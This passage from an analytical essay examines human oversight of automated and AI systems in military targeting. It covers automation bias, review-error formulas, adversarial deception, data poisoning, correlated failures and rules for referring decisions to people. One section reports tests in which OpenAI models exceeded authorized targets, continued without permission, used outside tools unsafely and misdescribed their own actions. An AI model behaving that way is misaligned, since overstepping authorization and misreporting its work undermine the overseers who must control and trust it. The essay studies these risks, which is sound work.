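A reviewer who catches only 30 percent raises it to

0.05 × 0.70 + 0.95 × 0.03 = 0.0635, or about 6.4 percent

Review reduces the total only if the errors it removes outnumber those it adds:

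e × c > (1 − e) × w

If the machine's error rate is 5 percent, the reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely to overrule a wrong output as a right one. This requirement becomes harder to meet as the machine improves. The table assumes that the reviewer still overrules 3 percent of correct outputs.

| Machine's error rate | Share of errors the reviewer must catch to break even |
|---|---|
| 20% | 12% |
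| 10% | 27% |
| 5% | 57% |
| 2.9% | 100% |
| 1% | Impossible |

If a machine errs in 1 percent of cases, a reviewer who catches every error can still raise the total to about 3 percent by wrongly overruling correct decisions. This mistake is common. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a study in which radiologists performed no better on average with AI predictions, because they gave the predictions too little weight.

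The formula treats all errors as equally bad, which is seldom right for a strike. The reviewer who catches 30 percent of errors stops 1.5 wrongful strikes in every 100 proposals and blocks 2.85 justified ones. This review does more good than harm if a wrongful strike is more than 1.9 times as harmful as blocking a justified one. Where staff can reconsider a blocked strike an hour later, the ratio of these harms may be far higher, and a reviewer who makes more mistakes than the machine can still save lives.

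The values of c and w for a given person depend on time, workload and information. If the reviewer relies on the same faulty record as the machine, as the staff who approved the Minab target did, c can fall close to zero.

### Design, training and accountability

If people miss most of a machine's errors and spoil some of its correct decisions, as these findings indicate, a force with an accurate machine might do better without human oversight. But this argument depends on supervisors continuing to work under the conditions that make them fail, and experiments show that some of those conditions can be changed.

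Mackworth found that his volunteers' performance did not decline when they alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, or when he told them after each signal whether they had caught it. Rotation is easy to arrange, but feedback requires someone to know the right answer, and a targeting staff often doesn't.

The way a system presents its advice also affects how much harm its errors do. In a 2001 experiment by Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder, 27 pilots flew simulated approaches in icing conditions. Some had a display that reported where ice was forming, others had one that told them what to do, and the rest had neither. Both displays helped when they were right, but when they were wrong, pilots did worse than those with no display, especially if the display gave commands.

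Another method is to make people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that this and similar techniques reduced overreliance on AI more than explanations did, but participants liked the most effective designs least. Software can also combine the two answers. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* reports that a statistical combination of one person's judgment with a machine's can be more accurate than a combination of two people's, even if the machine is less accurate than the person. The person and the machine have to judge the case separately, which also guards against the person simply agreeing with the machine.

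Training helps if people experience failures instead of only hearing about them. In a 2008 experiment by Elin Bahner and colleagues with 24 participants, those who encountered a few faulty recommendations during training later checked the system more thoroughly, although some still did not check enough. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training focused on automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong automated advice, but no less likely to miss problems the automation failed to flag. Having a second crew member reduced neither kind of error, so adding a reviewer won't necessarily make errors less likely.

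Drills have to include unexpected emergencies. Casner and colleagues found that 18 airline pilots responded well to emergencies presented in the familiar form used in training, but less reliably when the same emergencies came unexpectedly. Since 2019, US airlines have had to train pilots in simulators to recover from full stalls, which Air France 447's copilots had not practiced at cruising altitude. Tesla tried to correct its drivers' behavior without any training, by recalling two million cars in December 2023 for a software update that made alerts more prominent. By April 2024, regulators had opened an investigation into whether the update worked.

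Evidence is mixed on whether accountability reduces errors in using automation. In an experiment Skitka and colleagues published in 2000, students held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation-related errors. But in *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues imposed accountability on airline pilots and found no significant effect. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports that students and pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. People who feel accountable may already be more careful, so this finding does not show that a commander can produce the same effect by making someone sign for each target.

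## Whether civilian results carry over to war

Supervisors catch only some of a machine's errors, so a military that automates decisions depends heavily on the machine's reliability. Most of the evidence for that reliability comes from civilian work. Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, accuses philosophers of a double standard. He says they expect driverless cars to make roads safer because human error causes over 90 percent of traffic accidents, yet doubt that a weapon could distinguish soldiers from civilians, a task he considers no harder to program than driving through a city.

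Even if he is right about the programming, driving software had other advantages. Engineers tested it on the streets where it would drive and learned of its collisions immediately, and other drivers had little to gain by fooling it. Whether a civilian result carries over to war depends on whether similar conditions exist there.

### Six conditions behind civilian reliability

Civilian automation works best in stable conditions, where new cases resemble old ones. Runways stay in the same place, and propofol affects most patients in much the same way. In war, smoke, rubble and weather change what sensors record, and whether a target should be attacked can change after a weapon is launched. Laurent Gisel of the International Committee of the Red Cross, quoted in Savage Minds' *Autonomous Weapons and Killer Robots*, notes that a fighter may surrender or be wounded, which protects him from attack,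 and that civilians may enter the area.

Civilian automation also usually has no opponent, whereas an enemy in war looks for whatever a weapon handles badly. Dombrovszki grants in a footnote that camouflage and mimicry are common on a battlefield, but thinks this makes no difference to telling combatants from civilians, because everyone wants that distinction to be clear. Civilians and armies that obey the law do want this, but fighters hiding among civilians do not, and they would be the hardest people for the software to recognize.

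Engineers can find and correct faults when a system is used many times and its errors are discovered quickly. Waymo's cars drove 271 million miles, and their sensors recorded the collisions. Patriot crews, by contrast, engaged only 11 objects in the 2003 war, and an attacker who strikes a building may never learn who was inside.

Military AI is hard to test in the conditions where it will be used, for a related reason. In Breaking Defense's *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI*, Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, says that companies can test civilian AI on public roads, but military tests cannot really replicate what an enemy will do. Some of the enemy's methods will appear for the first time in battle.

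Civilian users mostly agree on the aim. Pilots, passengers and airlines, for example, all want the aircraft to land safely. But commanders on the same side can disagree about how much risk to civilians a target justifies. Until someone settles that question, engineers cannot know where to set a system's threshold, because a setting that reduces misses increases false alarms.

### A mortar shell and a person in the street

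Some military tasks meet most of these conditions. Since 2005 the US Army has used a land version of the Phalanx gun to shoot down mortar shells and rockets aimed at its bases. Once an unguided shell leaves the tube, physics largely determines its path, which is unlike any airliner's. Engineers can fire the same kinds of shells on a test range, and it is clear within seconds whether one got through. The enemy can fire more shells than the gun can handle, but has few ways to disguise them.

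Deciding whether a person in a city street is a fighter meets few of these conditions. Ramos gives the example of a child crouching by the road, who could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. A camera would record nearly the same image in all four cases.

| Condition | Landing an airliner | Shooting down mortar shells | Identifying a fighter in a street |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable conditions | Yes | Mostly | No |
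| No opponent | Yes | No, but disguise is difficult | No |
| Many repetitions | Yes | Yes, including test firings | Many encounters, but they vary greatly |
| Prompt knowledge of errors | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
| Testing in the setting of use | Yes | Largely | Only in part |
| Agreed aims | Yes | Yes, among those on the base | Often not |

Auto GCAS also does well on this list, since avoiding the ground doesn't involve overcoming countermeasures. So does forecasting which parts of an armored vehicle will fail. *Helping Humans and Computers Fight Together* (Bellotti, 2021) recommends using AI for this.

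A commander can make a weapon's task easier by choosing where to use it. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes an attack two years earlier, probably the first in which autonomous drones killed people. Ten drones hit a field near Bakhmut in Ukraine and killed at least two combatants. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," a Ukrainian drone maker said of the selected area. If only enemy soldiers are in the field, the software hardly has to tell soldiers from civilians, because the person who chose the field has already done so. That person can be wrong, and the situation can change. Castellanos-Jankiewicz also reports that weapons of this kind killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026.

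### How an enemy exploits weak points

Scharre's 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds* describes a test in which eight US Marines tried to reach a robot without its software detecting them. Engineers had spent several days training the software on Marines walking around. Two Marines somersaulted for 300 meters, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. The software detected none of the eight. Newer software would probably recognize a Marine under a box, but the Marines needed little time or imagination to find situations missing from the training data.

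A simple formula shows why a test result can lose its value so quickly. Let s be the share of cases that exploit a weakness, e₁ the error rate in those cases and e₂ the error rate in all others:

overall error rate = s × e₁ + (1 − s) × e₂

Suppose the software errs in 50 percent of the cases that exploit a given weakness and 1 percent of the rest. If such cases make up 1 percent of the total, the overall error rate is about 1.5 percent. If the enemy raises their share to 60 percent, the error rate rises to about 30 percent, although the software has not changed. On a road, that share depends on weather and traffic. In war, the enemy influences it, limited mainly by the resources needed to exploit the weakness. This is probably why Ukraine's interception rate against ballistic missiles fell in 2025.

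Decoys fool people too, so an enemy's adaptation does not automatically favor human operators over machines. But a human sentry can still be suspicious of something they have never seen before, such as a walking fir tree.

Jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its operator. Jaura (2026) notes in *When Machines Decide Who Dies* that drones able to continue toward their targets without contact are useful for this reason. Armies therefore have the most reason to rely on autonomy when the operator can no longer stop a mistake. An error rate measured with a supervisor connected does not apply after the link fails.

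An enemy can also tamper with the examples a system learns from, which engineers call data poisoning. Breaking Defense cites a civilian case, Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which began posting racist abuse after users taught it to. Spam filters and fraud detection also face people who adapt to them, so they are a better guide to war than an autopilot is. These systems remain useful because companies update them constantly and can easily undo most mistakes, but a military cannot undo a wrongful strike.

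### One flaw across a whole force

An average error rate also doesn't show whether errors happen together. Suppose each of 1,000 drones has a 1 percent chance of choosing a wrong target on a given day. If their errors are independent, about 10 drones will err each day, and there will almost never be a day with more than 25 errors. If all the errors instead come from a shared flaw that affects every drone on one day in a hundred, the average is still 10 errors a day, but all 1,000 happen on the same day.

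How much harm a shared flaw does depends on how soon someone stops it:

wrongful attacks = attacks per hour × share affected × hours until someone stops them

At 200 attacks an hour, with the flaw affecting 10 percent of them, a force will have made 10 wrongful attacks if it notices after half an hour and 240 if it notices after 12 hours. It may well take 12 hours to notice a flaw like the one Breaking Defense imagines, in which software mistakes construction workers carrying pipes for insurgents with rocket launchers, because each report would record another successful strike on insurgents.

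Bellotti, who worked for a defense software company, saw the same pattern in computer networks. Automating the setup of servers eliminated many typing mistakes, but the errors that remained could spread through several systems almost instantly. One such bug disabled a large part of the internet for hours in November 2020. She concludes that automation can make failures less common but far more serious. She also warns that people stop preparing for a system to fail when it rarely does. For this reason, Google has deliberately caused faults in its own internal services.

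Human forces have common-cause failures too. The standing order to label aircraft from Iran "unknown assumed enemy" applied to every ship in the area, and everyone who reviewed the Minab target relied on the same entry. But people usually act more slowly than software, and they don't all respond to the same order in the same way, so someone is more likely to object.

### Why an autopilot is a poor guide to modern AI

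An autopilot has only a few inputs, such as height and speed, so engineers can calculate how it will respond over the whole range of flight. A learned system's behavior depends on millions or billions of fitted numbers, so engineers have to find out how it will respond mainly by testing it.

General-purpose models, such as the one inside Maven, are even harder to assess. The same model may rank targets and draft legal memos, following instructions in ordinary language. Nobody can test it under all the conditions in which it will operate, because nobody can list them all.

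METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has measured how their performance changes when users require more reliability. It times human experts on software tasks and estimates how long a task can be before a model's chance of success falls to a given level. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls this length the model's time horizon. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's figures for 50 and 80 percent success, as of October 2026. The last column extends METR's curve to 99 percent.

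| Model | 50 percent success | 80 percent success | 99 percent success (extrapolation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | about 20 seconds |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | about 3 minutes |

On METR's curve, the logarithm of the odds of success falls in proportion to the logarithm of the task's length. Success at 80 percent means odds of 4 to 1, and 99 percent means 99 to 1, so

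99% horizon = 50% horizon / (50% horizon / 80% horizon)^(ln 99 / ln 4)

where the exponent is about 3.3. METR itself reports no 99 percent horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and the result would depend heavily on the method. It also considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The last column therefore shows only roughly how steep the drop could be.

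None of these figures measures the reliability a weapon needs. A system that succeeds 80 percent of the time fails 200 times in 1,000. METR's tasks are also self-contained and clearly specified, software can score them, and no enemy interferes. The failures are also concentrated in particular tasks. On tasks that took experts between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third, so retrying would not have helped with the tasks it always failed.

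Performance can drop even in an ordinary office. OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to the Russian-language *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Success ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI cautions that staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks at the research group Epoch AI, and none met its standard for employees. Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly overstate the length of task that AI can handle in practice.

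AI models seem particularly weak at judgment. METR's November update added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff did not consider any of the evaluations that models designed for them useful. Developers can improve a model quickly where software can check its answers, as in coding and mathematics, but software cannot check in the same way whether a man at a window intends to shoot.

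### GPT-6.1 Astra and the limits of authority

A commander who activates an autonomous weapon sets limits, such as an area, a period and a class of targets. OpenAI tests whether its models respect similar limits. The company's September 2026 model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test in which models faced a difficult or impossible task and could go beyond the authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so 48 percent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

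Later that month, OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn’t quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model was better at finishing complex tasks. But according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it sometimes continued without asking permission or used outside tools when that could be unsafe, and it described its own actions less reliably.

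OpenAI found the problem in testing before release, but a perfect score for one version did not guarantee that the next would stay within its limits. Armed forces would face this problem often, because they would have to update their systems frequently as the enemy adapted.

### Arkin, Heller and their critics

The roboticist Ronald Arkin made the best-known case for machines in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). He argued that a robot need not protect itself, so it can hold fire until it is sure, even if waiting leads to its destruction. It also feels no fear, anger or desire for revenge. Arkin thought robots could avoid scenario fulfillment, which medical experts suspected aboard the Vincennes. He cited a US Army survey from the Iraq war in which about 10 percent of soldiers and marines reported mistreating noncombatants. Those with high anger were nearly twice as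 likely to do so. Arkin expected robots to behave better than soldiers, though not perfectly, and he later supported a moratorium until they met legal standards.

His argument is strongest for killings that result from panic or rage. It does not apply to the Tornado, which Patriot's software misclassified, because emotion did not cause that error. A robot's owners also decide how long it waits before firing, and an army that values speed may program it to fire early.

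Heller argues in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that critics idealize soldiers, who have cognitive biases and physical limits as well as negative emotions. He thinks it is only a matter of time before autonomous weapons obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. He also thinks stress and anger do more harm in combat than compassion does good. He would replace "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human certification", which shifts attention from approving each attack to approving the weapon. That makes the transfer problem more serious, because certification depends on the quality of the tests behind it.

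Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic reply in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* that critics know soldiers are flawed, and that Heller has idealized the machine instead. They call the belief that autonomous weapons will morally outperform humans "an article of faith". As evidence that machines recognize objects well, Heller cites a company's claim of 94.78 percent accuracy. For telling real guns from fake ones, he uses a civilian result outside its setting, a figure of nearly 95 percent from a promotional video about a scanner for shopping malls and hotels.

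Their criticism shows that Heller's evidence is weak, but his prediction could still be true. Their own view that war with these weapons will be less humane is also a prediction. Some of the research they cite on the limits of computer vision dates from 2020, and the technology has improved since.

Ramos thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace, where there is little clutter, but not in close combat on the ground. "AI computes; it does not judge," he writes. His distinction is useful, but the military record suggests that whether a target is in the air or on the ground matters less than how easily it can be identified by its appearance. The Iranian airliner, the Tornado and both F/A-18s were in the air, where radar could track them, and the defenders still misidentified them or fired on a false track. Mortar shells are easier to deal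 with, even above a crowded base.

### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Several of these disputes are about facts. Heller thinks identifying combatants and recognizing surrender take little more than object recognition, while Ramos thinks they require understanding intent. An exercise could test this by having software and trained soldiers judge the same scenes, with a separate team free to deceive both. Military records could show how often fear or revenge leads to unlawful killing, which would indicate how many such killings Arkin's robots could prevent. Drills could measure how long a force takes to notice and stop a shared flaw.

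Heller thinks the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons is that states will go to war more readily if fewer of their soldiers die. This claim is probably too hard to test, because there are too few wars, with too many causes, to measure the effect. Dombrovszki adds that any military technology that gives one side a large advantage raises the same concern. *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Schwarz, 2026) focuses on a related question, whether present conduct is likely to lead to a more violent future.

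Other disagreements are moral. Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur whom Heller quotes, held that a machine cannot do justice to the gravity of a decision to kill, "even if it may be more accurate than humans". Heller objects that this would rule out autonomous weapons even if they meant fewer civilian deaths. Schwarz and Renic answer that technical effectiveness cannot be the only standard for judging war. Heller's case for the weapons depends on good test results, but someone who agrees with Heyns could oppose them even if every result were favorable.

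## When safe performance needs a human operator

Another argument for keeping an operator is that people sometimes save a system when its automation fails or when something happens that nobody planned for. This argument depends on error rates, unlike Heyns's objection to machines that kill. The best-known rescues are real achievements, but the operator's part in them was often narrower than popular accounts suggest.

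### Qantas 72 and Qantas 32

On October 7, 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330 with 315 people on board, was cruising off Western Australia when one of its three air data units began sending false readings. *In-flight upset* (2011), the report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), explains why the flight computers failed to reject them. The computers normally averaged the values from units 1 and 2 to find the angle at which the wings met the air. If either value differed sharply from those of the other two units, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This filter worked well unless a second false spike came 1.2 seconds after the first. That happened on Flight 72, and the computers pushed the nose down.

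The first dive threw people who were not wearing seat belts against the ceiling. The captain pulled back on his stick, but the controls did not respond for about two seconds. A second, milder dive followed less than three minutes later. The two dives injured at least 119 people, 12 of them seriously.

The captain had good reason to distrust the automation. Stall and overspeed warnings kept sounding, although nothing else suggested the aircraft was too slow or too fast. His own display was fluctuating, so he flew by the first officer's display and the standby instruments, which were steady. He flew without the autopilot and landed 50 minutes after the first dive. But he did not prevent either dive, and the ATSB thought it very unlikely that the flaw could have led to anything worse. Design reviews and tests had missed the flaw, which affected an aircraft's path only once in more than 28 million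 flight hours. Airbus has since redesigned the filter.

On November 4, 2010, an engine turbine disc burst on a Qantas Airbus A380 climbing out of Singapore with 469 people on board. Fragments pierced the left wing and cut wiring there, and another fragment cut the backup wires for some of the same systems. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that the damage exceeded what was predicted by the model regulators gave manufacturers for such failures. The cockpit display listed many faults, each with its own procedure.

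Because the aircraft was controllable and had plenty of fuel, the crew circled while they worked through the list. One pilot went into the cabin to inspect the wing. A passenger, who was also a Qantas pilot, pointed out what looked like a leak on the tail-camera picture on the seatback screens. The crew declined some of the fuel transfers the display called for because they doubted the fuel system was intact. They also tested how the damaged aircraft handled before landing.

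The display's software matched procedures to faults one by one, while the pilots could consider whether a procedure still made sense on an aircraft with a hole in its wing. They also had more help than usual, because a training check had put five pilots in the cockpit.

### US Airways 1549

On January 15, 2009, an Airbus A320 hit a flock of birds at about 2,800 feet, shortly after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York, and lost almost all thrust in both engines. The captain considered returning to LaGuardia or landing at Teterboro in New Jersey, decided he could reach neither, and landed on the Hudson River three and a half minutes after the collision. All 155 people survived.

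The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) recorded that the crew's checklist and terrain warning system were poorly suited to the situation. The checklist called for 300 knots to restart the engines, but the aircraft never exceeded 214. The checklist was written for a failure at high altitude, where a crew can descend to gain speed. The warning system repeated "pull up" until the recording ended, because its designers had not provided for a deliberate landing on water. Without thrust, pulling up would soon have stalled the aircraft.

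Automation also helped the captain. About ten seconds after the collision, he started the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail that generates electricity. The crew would not have reached that step in the checklist until much later. Starting it early kept the computers' envelope protection working, which guarded against a stall as he slowed to land on the river.

Investigators later had pilots fly the same emergency in a simulator. Those who turned toward an airport immediately reached a runway in 8 of 15 attempts. In one further attempt, a pilot waited 35 seconds before turning, to allow for the time a surprised crew needs to understand what has happened, and did not reach the runway. The captain's choice was therefore sound, but an automatic system that diagnosed the problem correctly might have turned sooner and landed at LaGuardia. The automation on board had no procedure for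 this emergency, but the rescue does not show that no machine could have handled it.

The NTSB credited the crew's decisions and teamwork for the survival of everyone on board. But its report, which *Sully's Challenge* reprints, also says the successful ditching mostly resulted from "a series of fortuitous circumstances". The weather was clear and rescue boats were close by. The aircraft also carried rafts for flights over open water, though the rules did not require them on this route.

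### Petrov's false alarm

Just after midnight on September 26, 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the command center near Moscow, had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. The computer gave the alarm its highest reliability rating. Petrov correctly reported a false alarm. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the flame of rocket engines.

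Petrov later told the Washington Post that people do not start a war with only five missiles. He also knew that the system was new and had been rushed into service. The staff who watched the satellite images had not seen a launch, and ground radar, which would have detected real missiles some minutes later, never showed any. His main advantage was knowing what an American first strike would probably look like. The computer compared infrared signals with the signature of a launch, and nobody had programmed it to check whether the attack made sense.

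He was far from certain, and later put the odds at about even. He also did not control the missiles. If he had reported an attack, Soviet leaders would still have had to decide whether to respond, and nobody knows what they would have done.

### Why famous rescues are weak evidence

People remember operators who were right to overrule a machine, but they are less likely to hear about those who were wrong to, unless the result was a disaster. In 2012, the crew of a Sukhoi Superjet decided that a warning was false, and 45 people died. Most of the bail judges who overrode a risk algorithm also did worse than the algorithm.

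Rescues by machines get less attention too. When a collision-avoidance order keeps two aircraft apart, few passengers know about it. A list of human rescues therefore shows what operators can do, but not how often they improve on the machine. Measuring that requires every case in which an operator could have overruled the machine, including those where doing so was a mistake.

### Screeners who overrode faulty scores

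*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to study how call screeners responded to wrong risk scores. The screeners answer calls about possible child abuse and neglect and decide which to investigate. From August 2016, they saw a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records on the family. The most serious cases carried a "mandatory" label, and screeners needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them. It later emerged that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, which made some scores too high and others too low. The researchers recalculated what the software should have displayed and compared it with the screeners' decisions.

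The screeners paid attention to the tool. Before it arrived, they investigated 58 percent of the cases that would have earned the mandatory label, and afterward 71 percent. But they did not rely on its score alone. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose true score was higher than the one displayed and about 30 percent of the rest. Social workers then visited the families and offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose displayed score was too low and to 15 percent of the others, which suggests that the screeners had recognized real risk.

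The screeners were less good at spotting scores that were too high. They declined to investigate 43 percent of the cases that carried the mandatory label by mistake, only modestly more than the 34 percent they declined among all cases with that label. In most of the lower score bands, they showed no clear sign of noticing an exaggerated score. Missing a child in danger is probably the worse error for a screener, so caution may partly explain why they were better at spotting scores that were too low.

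The study compares scores with what the formula should have produced, not with what later happened to every child. It was also retrospective, so it cannot show why the screeners did well. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that likely reasons include that screeners could listen to the call and look up the correct records themselves, had time to do so, and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. It is unclear whether people hired later would do as well.

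### Conditions for useful human control

These cases, and the failures in earlier sections, point to five conditions under which an operator is likely to add something.

1. The situation lies outside the conditions in which engineers tested the machine. Inside those conditions, a good machine errs so rarely that a reviewer can easily add more errors than he removes.
2. The operator has information that does not come from the machine or its sources, such as a second instrument, a view out of the window or a phone call.
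3. There is time to use that information.
4. The operator is practiced at the task and has the authority to refuse. The National Research Council's *Human Elements of Team Decision Making* (2014) suggests that teams sometimes switch the automation off, so that people stay in practice and learn what it cannot do.
5. The decision depends on aims or values as well as facts.

The second, third and fourth conditions separate the rescues fairly well from two of the military failures:

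| Case | Independent information | Time | Practice and authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qantas 72 | Steady readings on other instruments | 50 minutes after the first dive | Captain flew by hand, but the controls briefly ignored him |
| Qantas 32 | A view of the damaged wing | More than an hour | Five pilots, free to decline a procedure |
| US Airways 1549 | A view of the river and the city | Three and a half minutes | Experienced crew, but no training in ditching without power |
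| Petrov | Knowledge of how an attack would probably begin | Minutes | Knew the system's weaknesses and could report his own view |
| Tornado, 2003 | Very little, because communications were poor | About a minute | Crew trained to trust the software |
| Minab, 2026 | Reviewers relied on the same outdated record | Probably minutes per target | Trained staff with authority to refuse |

The Minab reviewers show that the authority to refuse is not enough, because a person who sees no reason to refuse will not use it. The crew of Flight 1549 show that an operator can manage with little time if the relevant facts are easy to see. These conditions come from a few cases, so they are a reasonable guide but not a tested theory.

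The fifth condition differs from the others because it concerns judgments that have no ground truth. Under the law of war's proportionality rule, an attack is forbidden if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Suppose software correctly predicts that destroying a bridge will delay an enemy brigade by a day and kill four civilians. No further measurement will show whether that harm is excessive. Nobody can calculate an error rate for such judgments, so the claim that a machine errs less has no clear meaning here. A person has to make the judgment and defend it, either for the particular attack or in the rules that the machine applies.

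If the factual conditions fail, requiring a person's approval may do little for safety, though it may still matter for responsibility. The approval identifies someone who had to consider the attack and can explain it to a court, a commander or the victims' families. But holding that person responsible is fair only if they could have decided otherwise for good reasons. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled.

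### When to refer a case to a person

A force that cannot have a person study every target needs a rule for choosing which ones to refer. Decision analysis supplies one. Let p be the probability that a target is valid, C_F the cost of a wrongful attack and C_M the cost of missing a valid target. Correct decisions cost nothing. Then

expected cost of attacking = (1 − p) × C_F

expected cost of holding fire = p × C_M

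Attacking has the lower expected cost when

p > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

If a wrongful attack is nine times as bad as a missed target, the threshold is 0.9, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 0.99. The threshold may be much lower for a ship's crew facing a missile.

Referring the case is a third option. It makes sense only if the person's expected errors on such cases, plus the cost of delay, come to less than the cheaper of the other two options:

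cost of referral = (1 − p) × a × C_F + p × r × C_M + D

Here a is the share of invalid targets the person would wrongly approve, r is the share of valid targets the person would wrongly reject, and D is the loss caused by delay.

Take a missed target as one unit of cost and a wrongful attack as nine. Suppose the software gives a truck an 80 percent chance of being a valid target. Attacking has an expected cost of 0.2 × 9, or 1.8, and holding fire costs 0.8, so on its own the software should hold fire. An analyst with a separate source would wrongly approve 10 percent of invalid targets and reject 20 percent of valid ones, and the delay costs 0.2:

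0.2 × 0.10 × 9 + 0.8 × 0.20 × 1 + 0.2 = 0.54

The software should refer the truck. With the same analyst, the best option changes as p changes:

| Probability that the target is valid | Attack | Hold fire | Refer | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 4.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | Hold fire |
| 0.80 | 1.80 | 0.80 | 0.54 | Refer |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.47 | Refer |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.99 | 0.41 | Attack |

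Referral is best for probabilities between about 0.65 and 0.95. Outside that range, the analyst's mistakes and the delay do more harm than referral prevents. If the analyst had only the software's data and wrongly approved 60 percent of invalid targets, the loss from referring the truck would be at least 1.28 even if he rejected no valid ones, and holding fire would be better.

Researchers have built systems on this principle. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite software that learns when to hand a case to a person. They also cite a medical diagnosis method that divided cases between software and doctors and was more accurate than either alone. The National Research Council describes guards who let a surveillance system act by itself only when its confidence exceeds a threshold, or only in ways that destroy nothing, such as sounding an alarm or turning on lights. The Council adds that gathering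 more information is often the best choice if it could change the decision.

The rule has a serious weakness, because it relies on the machine's own estimate of p. The estimate has to be calibrated, so that about 80 percent of the targets rated 0.8 are valid. But learned systems can give high ratings to wrong answers in unfamiliar cases, where a person would be most useful. Petrov's computer gave its false alarm the highest confidence rating. A program working from the database entry for the Minab school might well have rated the school a near-certain military site and never referred it to a person. A force therefore also needs to refer targets to a person, whatever the machine's estimate, when the imagery is old, two databases disagree, or a school or hospital is nearby.

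The rule also does not determine whether an attack is lawful. The law requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, and it can prohibit them from striking a valid target because of who is nearby.

### A machine that can only refuse

In *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, Galliott and Scholz (2018) propose that a person choose the target and that software in the weapon be able only to call off the attack. Most proposals for safer targeting do the reverse and let a person stop the machine. The software would call off the attack if it unexpectedly detected something the law protects, such as a red cross, a hospital on its stored map or a signal of surrender. They call this "MinAI", for minimally just AI, and contrast it with "MaxAI", such as Arkin's design for a robot that would judge every question about what it may attack, including proportionality.

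MinAI is appealing because the software only has to recognize a short list of forbidden things and never has to decide that killing someone is justified. If it fails to recognize a hospital, the attack goes ahead as it would have without the software. The error it adds is the false veto, which spares a valid target. No one can review a veto in a missile's last seconds, so each false veto loses the shot.

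Software that vetoes attacks on protected sites can be worth having even if it recognizes only half of those sites. In a hypothetical example, 10 of 1,000 planned attacks are aimed at protected sites by mistake. The software stops 5 of them, but it also wrongly vetoes 2 percent of the other attacks, or about 20. If a wrongful attack is nine times as bad as a missed target, the software prevents harm equal to 45 missed targets and causes about 20.

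Such a check is needed. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (Devitt, Scholz and colleagues, 2021) cites an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents in which military forces harmed civilians. Most resulted from human error, with attackers either missing signs that civilians were present or mistaking civilians for fighters. The hospital in Kunduz was one of several that forces struck despite their being on a no-strike list.

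Devitt and colleagues also note that dust or darkness can hide a red cross, that an infrared sensor may not distinguish its color from the background, and that some field hospitals are in tents. Emblems could therefore be only one input, alongside current lists of protected places.

An enemy could also paint a red cross on an ammunition truck. Galliott and Scholz answer that this is a war crime and that the Red Cross could help identify false markings. A pattern that people overlook could also prevent software from recognizing a real emblem. In one experiment, marks that looked like wear led a program to classify stop signs as speed limit signs every time. In a second team's test, software that first had to locate the sign in a scene, as a weapon would, still recognized it every time. Galliott and Scholz find the second result more realistic but accept that more research is needed.

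The largest gap is that most civilians carry no emblem. Software of this kind would probably not have saved Zemari Ahmadi in Kabul, because neither his car nor his house had any special protection it could recognize.

### Certification before use

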